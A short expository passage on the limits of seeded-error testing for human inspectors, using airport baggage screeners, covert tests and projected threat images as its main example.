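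How hard the seeded errors are to find largely determines the result. In the covert tests, the odds of finding an item in the most complex group were about an eighth of those in the simplest. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, compared with 21% at this airport. A test with items of unknown difficulty therefore cannot establish the miss rate for real threats.

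Seeding can also introduce a new error. A screener who reports a threat and learns that it was not a projection may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend continuing covert tests with real objects to remind screeners that a threat may be real.

Testers can seed only the kinds of error they know about. If a procedure contains a mistake that nobody has noticed, a worker and checker could both do well on the test and still miss that mistake every time.
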